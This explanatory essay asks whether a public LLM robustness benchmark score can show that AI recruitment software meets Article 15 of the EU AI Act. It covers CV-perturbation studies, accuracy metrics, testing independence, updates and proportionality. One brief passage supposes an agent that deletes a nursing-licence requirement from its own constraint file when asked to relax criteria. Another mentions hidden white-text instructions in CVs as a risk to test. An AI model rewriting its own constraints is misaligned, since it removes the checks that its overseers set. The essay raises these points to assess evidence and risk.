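Suppose the recruitment firm builds its software on a model with a public robustness score of 0.90, from a university suite that uses misspelt and reworded exam questions. The firm files the score as evidence that its software meets the robustness requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. That conclusion follows only if six premises are true:

1. The test measures the robustness that the Act requires.
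2. The firm sells the same thing that the testers tested.
3. The test conditions cover the foreseeable use of the software.
4. A justified threshold separates appropriate from inappropriate performance, and 0.90 is above it.
5. The testers were competent and independent, and other people can reproduce the result.
6. The result still holds after updates.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only $0.9^6$, or 53%, sure that all six are true.

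A test has construct validity if it measures the right property. The main objection here is that exam questions leave out much of Article 15, such as fail-safe plans. The firm can answer this by using the score only as evidence of how the model handles altered text and testing the other requirements separately. The other premises are harder to defend.

### The model is one part of the product

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 checklist items, with 488 guiding questions for companies in the firm's position. The questions prompt a provider to collect evidence, but they don't specify which answers would be good enough. The team, from universities in Pisa and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, has not yet tested them with users.

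The paper describes recruitment software as a sequence of five stages. The table gives an example of a failure at each stage and shows whether the model's public score covers it.

| Stage | Possible failure | Does the public score cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the CV | The software mixes up the lines of a two-column CV | No |
| Turning the text into numbers for comparison | "Ward sister" and "senior nurse" appear unrelated | No |
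| Scoring the applicant | A typing error lowers the mark | Partly, through exam questions |
| Making a shortlist | A one-point change drops someone below the cut-off | No |
| Final decision by a recruiter | The recruiter accepts the ranking without reading the CVs | No |

In the firm's defence, the model does the hardest part of the work, and it would be wasteful for every customer to repeat the same tests on it. But the model's score doesn't show whether the product is more or less robust than the model. The product can be less robust if its software drops a nursing licence from a CV before passing it to the model, or more robust if it sends doubtful cases to a person.

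The firm's set-up affects results even at the scoring stage. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, had small open models score invented CVs, with and without the markers that chat models expect around a user's text. Llama 3.1 8B gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 62% of pairs without the markers and 78% with them. For Gemma 2 2B, adding the markers alone raised this share from 29% to 58%, but it also raised the share of decisions that changed with the CV's presentation, from 36% to 46%.

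A model's name also does not guarantee that the firm is using what the testers used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, and that this version differed substantially from the one Meta released. *IBIB* (2026), a test protocol from the software company Iterate.ai, distinguishes systems by serving route rather than by model name, so the same model reached through two hosting companies counts as two systems.

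The firm could address this by testing its finished software, but Punzi and colleagues warn that it may lack information about a closed model. Under the Act, the model's maker need only give the firm a general description, while the AI Office and national authorities can obtain fuller documentation. The two companies are supposed to cover the rest in a written agreement. The Act encourages the AI Office to recommend voluntary terms for such agreements, but the Office had not yet published them.

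This gap matters more for explaining a failure than for finding one. The firm can count how often a typing error changes a recommendation without knowing how the model was trained. But to work out why the software ranks one group of nurses lower, the firm may need information that only the model's maker has.

### Applicants don't write like exam questions

A public robustness test usually covers typing errors and paraphrases, but two equally qualified applicants can present the same career very differently. Chen and Xiao measured how much this matters:

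1. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, an American database of jobs, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified.
2. They wrote each candidate's CV in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that can result from file conversion.
3. A program rejected any version that lost a required fact or added a skill, which left 505 of 510.
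4. Each model scored every CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.
5. They counted how often the result for a pair changed when both CVs switched from the original to another form.

Llama 3.1 8B, which was best at identifying the stronger candidate, changed 29.6% of its decisions. Across the six models, each in its main set-up, the figure ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, a jumbled layout changed 47% of decisions, AI-polished prose 40% and extra words 25%.

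In one in five of the pairs behind these figures, the candidates are equally qualified, so a tiny change in either score can reverse the decision. Even if Llama changed all of those decisions, it must also have changed about 12% of its decisions between candidates of different quality. Some of the changes may also be random, and the study doesn't report how often a model gave the same CV a different score.

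Stability alone isn't enough either. A simple keyword-matching program changed only 4% of its decisions when CVs were rewritten, partly because the rewritten CVs kept most of the keywords. But it identified the stronger candidate in just 49% of pairs.

The tests used small models and invented candidates, and none used a complete recruitment product, so the percentages don't predict how the firm's software would perform. But they do show why a score based on misspelt exam questions is weak evidence of how a model handles CVs.

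In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) at Princeton generated pairs of CVs from 186 real job advertisements. In each pair, one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of the pairs. But real applicants rarely differ so neatly, since one nurse may have more experience and another a specialist certificate. The researchers call a high score on their test necessary but not sufficient for validity in real use. They also found that models often chose between two equally qualified candidates when they should have declined to.

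The Act covers the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It doesn't require a test to include every possible CV, which would be impossible, so the firm could argue that a random sample of past applications is enough. Such a sample would cover the common cases well but could easily miss rare ones. If 1% of applicants use a layout that the software can't read, a random sample of 149 applications has a 22% chance of including none of them.

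The firm should therefore test known risks in addition to the random sample. Punzi and colleagues' questions suggest several, such as instructions hidden in white text and executives being assessed with software designed for engineers. The firm should report these results separately, because combining them with the random sample would distort the estimate for ordinary applicants.

### What level of accuracy is appropriate?

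Even with a perfect test of the finished product, the firm would still have to decide what result is good enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, by law and computing researchers at Maastricht and Tübingen (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), argues that this involves choosing which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and where to set the threshold. It argues that these choices are partly technical and partly about values.

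Their example is an app said to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

The recruitment firm faces the same problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable for a nursing job, and the firm has two versions of its software:

| | Version A | Version B | Rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
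| Suitable applicants put forward | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants put forward | 150 of 950 | 25 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall (suitable applicants found) | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision (suitable among those put forward) | 23% | 50% | None put forward |

Version B has the higher accuracy, but it misses half of the suitable applicants and is no more accurate than rejecting everyone. Version A finds nearly all the suitable applicants but gives the recruiter 195 applications to read instead of 50. Missing a suitable nurse lowers accuracy by the same amount as giving the recruiter an unsuitable application to read.

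The firm could give the two errors different weights. If missing a suitable applicant is $U$ times as bad as making the recruiter read an unsuitable application, the total harm is $5U + 150$ for A and $25U + 25$ for B, so A is better if $U$ is more than 6.25. No experiment can determine $U$, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that assuming one number can compare such different harms is already a value judgement. The errors also affect different people, since B saves the employer time while most of the harm falls on the rejected nurses.

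A combined metric can hide this choice. The F-score combines precision and recall, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how much recall counts:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,TP}{(1+\beta^2)\,TP + \beta^2\,FN + FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of suitable applicants put forward, $FN$ the number missed, and $FP$ the number of unsuitable applicants put forward. With $\beta = 1$, B scores 0.50 and A scores 0.37, but with $\beta = 2$, A scores 0.57 and B scores 0.50. A reader who sees only the final score can't tell what the firm valued. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues therefore favour separate metrics, although the firm then needs a threshold for each.

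Measuring accuracy also requires the firm to choose which groups the test data must represent. The Act requires the technical documentation to give accuracy for the specific groups on which the firm intends to use the system. If 10 of the 50 suitable nurses trained abroad and the software finds 7 of those 10, the 95% confidence interval for that group's recall runs from about 35% to 93%. The firm would need many more such applicants before it could claim that the software treats them as well as the others.

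One option is to set the threshold at the performance of a human recruiter, but the firm must still decide whether that means an average recruiter or the best one. The threshold should also depend on what the software does. A recall of 90% may be fine if the software only sets the order in which a recruiter reads every application. But if it rejects applicants without a person reading their applications, one suitable nurse in ten would lose the chance of a job.

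A score can sometimes show an "appropriate" level, even though appropriateness isn't a measurable fact. A legal limit on drivers' blood alcohol is also a value choice, but a breath test can still show whether someone is over it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly argues that fundamental rights and numerical risk are compatible, and that the Act depends on some such quantification. It favours putting severity first instead of simply multiplying each harm by its probability. For the recruitment firm, this could mean setting a strict limit on unfair rejections before considering how much reading time the software saves.

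A public authority sets the alcohol limit, but under the AI Act the provider sets its own threshold. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no major framework has specified acceptable risk in measurable terms. This is true of the EU, but China's pass rates for generative AI are at least a partial exception.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that European standards will fill the gap, because standards bodies tend to avoid hard questions of value and high-risk systems have such varied uses. They conclude that uniform thresholds "cannot work". Their argument is convincing for high-risk systems as a whole, but less so for a single narrow use. Employers, nurses' unions and regulators could perhaps agree on a minimum recall for software that rejects nurses' applications. Until such a minimum exists, the firm has to defend its own figure, and its case would be stronger if applicants had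 some say in setting that figure.

### Funding, spin-offs and peer review

The Act lets providers of recruitment software do their own testing, so a test doesn't have to be independent to count. But independence affects how far an authority or customer should trust the result. University tests look attractive for this reason, though many academic groups depend on the companies whose models they test.

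The clearest warning comes from outside the universities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders who didn't know about the access couldn't take that possibility into account.

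Companies also give researchers credits for computing and model access. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined the funding statements of 104,226 papers that cite large AI models. Papers that acknowledged such credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to involve a model with downloadable parameters. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were slightly more likely to involve one. This may be because a donated processor can run any model, whereas credits work only on the company's own platform.

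The evidence is weak because the gap halves after adjustment for model size. In the 61,689 papers with complete data on the authors' countries, it shrinks to 1.1 points and is no longer statistically significant. The study also covers science in general, not groups that test models. A group that tests closed models has to use them, and without credits it might have to leave out the most expensive ones. The greater risk is probably to reproducibility, since nobody can rerun a test on a closed model after its maker has withdrawn it.

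Conflicts of interest are also hard to detect when nobody reports them. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's sample, 44% of papers had no funding statement. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers generally know they should report payments and shares, but disagree about whether past funding, special access to data or joint work counts as a competing interest.

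Spin-offs create a different incentive. LatticeFlow AI, which helped ETH Zurich build COMPL-AI, could gain customers if companies adopt the suite as their usual test. The suite's results may still be correct, and its code is open to inspection, but an assessor should ask whether anyone involved earns money from the test's adoption, from clients passing it or from fixing the faults it finds. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to manage such risks to its impartiality, while a research group can publish a benchmark without doing so.

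Openness about funding doesn't guarantee that others can check a result. *IBIB* was written entirely by employees of Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems. The paper discloses this and reports that the company paid the full $245.99 cost of running the models, without vendor credits. But the test documents are private, and the paper acknowledges that readers therefore can't check the results. A university benchmark with public code and industry credits is easier to check but relies on industry support.

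Peer reviewers can object to a bad method or an exaggerated conclusion, and publication lets other people find mistakes. For example, four readers spotted the wrong consistency formula in the preprint of Princeton's reliability study. But reviewers usually judge a paper from its text and rarely rerun the experiments, and a preprint may have had no review at all. Reviewers also don't check whether a method suits nurses' CVs or whether the firm ran it properly. The firm has to show both itself, or pay a competent laboratory to do so.

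### When the software or the applicants change

A test result applies to the version tested. Punzi and colleagues ask providers to decide in advance which changes, such as a new version of the underlying model, count as substantial modifications. They also ask which tests the software must pass after a modification, and whether the logs link each substantial change to a new assessment.

A language-model product can keep its earlier evidence through frequent updates, because not every change is substantial. If every update cancelled that evidence, the provider might put off even a security fix. The provider can define limits within which it may adjust a setting, test the software at those limits and rerun a fixed set of tests after each update. This works only if the provider can tell that something has changed. With a hosted model, it should use a fixed version where the host offers one and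 also run the tests on a schedule.

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of how agents behave over long conversations, argues that an agent that rewrites the file containing its own constraints may have undergone a substantial modification. For example, if a recruiter asks an agent to "relax the criteria a little", the agent might delete the requirement for a nursing licence from its settings. The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so no authority has had to decide whether this argument is right.

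The result can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. If few applicants polished their CVs with AI when the firm ran its tests, and most do so a year later, the software will receive inputs that the tests hardly covered. Chen and Xiao's results suggest this could matter. The firm therefore needs to monitor the applications it receives as well as its own software updates.

### How much testing is enough?

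Testing every layout, language and update could cost more than a small firm can afford. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply the EU law principle of proportionality to this problem. Their article in *Science* concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk. Half of its 22 authors work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, but the European Commission states in *New paper in Science* (2026) that the views are the authors' own.

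Proportionality requires that a measure be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues translate this into three questions about a test:

- **Suitability:** does the test provide enough information about the risk? It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect meaningful differences, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous.
- **Necessity:** is there another test that is at least as informative and less of a burden? The burden includes money, computing, staff time and interference with the business.
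- **Balance:** is the burden clearly out of proportion to the information? This depends on how dangerous the model seems and on how much the company can afford.

One example compares three tests of whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and shows the model which section of code contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require the other two only if the model did well on it.

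Mougan and colleagues conclude that each of the three tests is the least burdensome way to obtain some level of information. They base this on descriptions of the tests and don't measure the information or the burden, so the example illustrates their reasoning more than it justifies choosing one test over another. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for making these comparisons.

The recruitment firm could similarly start by running a few hundred rewritten CVs through the software, which is quick and cheap. If the results were good, it could compare the software's rankings with those of experienced recruiters, and then run a trial in which recruiters read every application regardless of its rank. The trial would be reasonable for software that rejects people, but hard to justify for software that only sorts applications by date of arrival.

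Proportionality limits how much a regulator may demand, but it doesn't make weak evidence stronger. If no recommendation changes, a firm that tests 149 random applications can claim a limit of 2% on the rate of changes, while a smaller firm that can afford only 59 tests can claim only 5%. It might be fair to ask less of the smaller firm, but an applicant has less reason to trust its software. Mougan and colleagues partly address this by emphasizing that tests should continue until there is enough confidence in the estimate of risk.

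### Uses that need fewer premises

A public score is more useful when the firm draws a weaker conclusion from it, such as which models to test further. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, combines published results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks into ratings for 38 areas of banking. A bank has to complete security and legal checks on a supplier before it can test a model on internal data, and completing them for every candidate would take too long.

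Hudson's method gives each benchmark a weight:

$$w = \text{discrimination} \times \text{coverage} \times \text{recency}$$

Discrimination is how far apart the best models' scores are, coverage is the share of recent models with a score, and recency reflects how new those models are. Each runs from 0 to 1, and their product is the benchmark's weight. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 therefore gets a weight of only 0.054. This weighting removes tests that every model passes, but it also penalises specialised ones. A test of compliance work that few companies report would hardly count, even if it were the most relevant to a bank. Hudson acknowledges this limitation. The method also counts any lead on a benchmark as a win, however small.

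Such faults matter less for a shortlist, because later tests can catch a poor model that gets through. But those tests won't cover a good model that the firm has already excluded, so the shortlist should err towards including models. Hudson states that the ratings don't replace internal evaluation or legal and risk review.

Scores are also good for detecting whether an update has made the software worse. The firm runs the old and new versions on the same CVs, so a wrong answer key or an unrealistic CV often affects both equally. Suppose that on 500 CVs with known correct recommendations, the new version gets 12 wrong that the old one got right, and 3 right that the old one got wrong. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is a good reason to delay the update and examine the 12 cases. The comparison doesn't require an absolute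 threshold, but it can detect only the kinds of fault that the test CVs expose. The firm should also run the old version twice to see how much its answers vary by chance.

A score can also support one step in a documented argument. The firm might claim that typing errors rarely affect its recommendations, and cite a test of 149 real applications. It would need other evidence for its claims about hidden instructions, unusual layouts and human review. An assessor can then reject one step without rejecting the whole argument. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which applies the Fraunhofer catalogue to software that recognises emotions in faces, cautions that even a full assessment of this kind doesn't replace the conformity procedure the Act requires.

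### Why a failure can refute what a pass can't prove

If all software that meets the Act's requirements would pass a certain test, then software that fails the test doesn't meet them. But passing the test doesn't show that software meets the requirements, because the software may have a fault that the test doesn't cover.

Suppose 100 of 200 recruitment products meet the requirements. A robustness test passes 95 of those 100, but it also passes 60 of the other 100, because their faults are unrelated to robustness. A pass therefore raises the chance that a product meets the requirements from 50% to 61% (95 of the 155 that pass), while a failure lowers it to 11% (5 of the 45 that fail).

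The difference comes from what the test leaves out. If the test caught 95 of the 100 bad products, 95% of those that passed would be good, so a pass would be strong evidence. But no single benchmark comes close to covering everything in Article 15.

A failure counts only if it involves the product on sale, in a foreseeable use, and is scored correctly. If the answer key is wrong or the tester used an outdated version, the failure is evidence about the test or the old version. A failure by the underlying model on a public benchmark doesn't by itself refute a claim about the software, because the software may catch the model's mistakes.

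What a test can show also depends on the type of claim. If the firm claims that no applicant can raise their rank with hidden text, one confirmed success refutes it. If it claims that typing errors change at most 2% of recommendations, one changed recommendation doesn't refute it. But if an outside tester draws 200 applications at random and finds that typing errors change 12 recommendations, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of 12 or more changes would be less than 0.1% if the claim were true. The same 12 changes would be much weaker evidence if the tester had searched for the CVs most likely to cause trouble, because the claim is about the average over all applications.

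Mougan and colleagues observe that a model that clearly can't exploit a software flaw even with help is unlikely to manage it in real conditions, whereas success on such an easy test is only a weak sign of danger. Failing an easy test can therefore be enough to rule out a serious cyber risk, but for recruitment software such a test can only show that the product does not conform.
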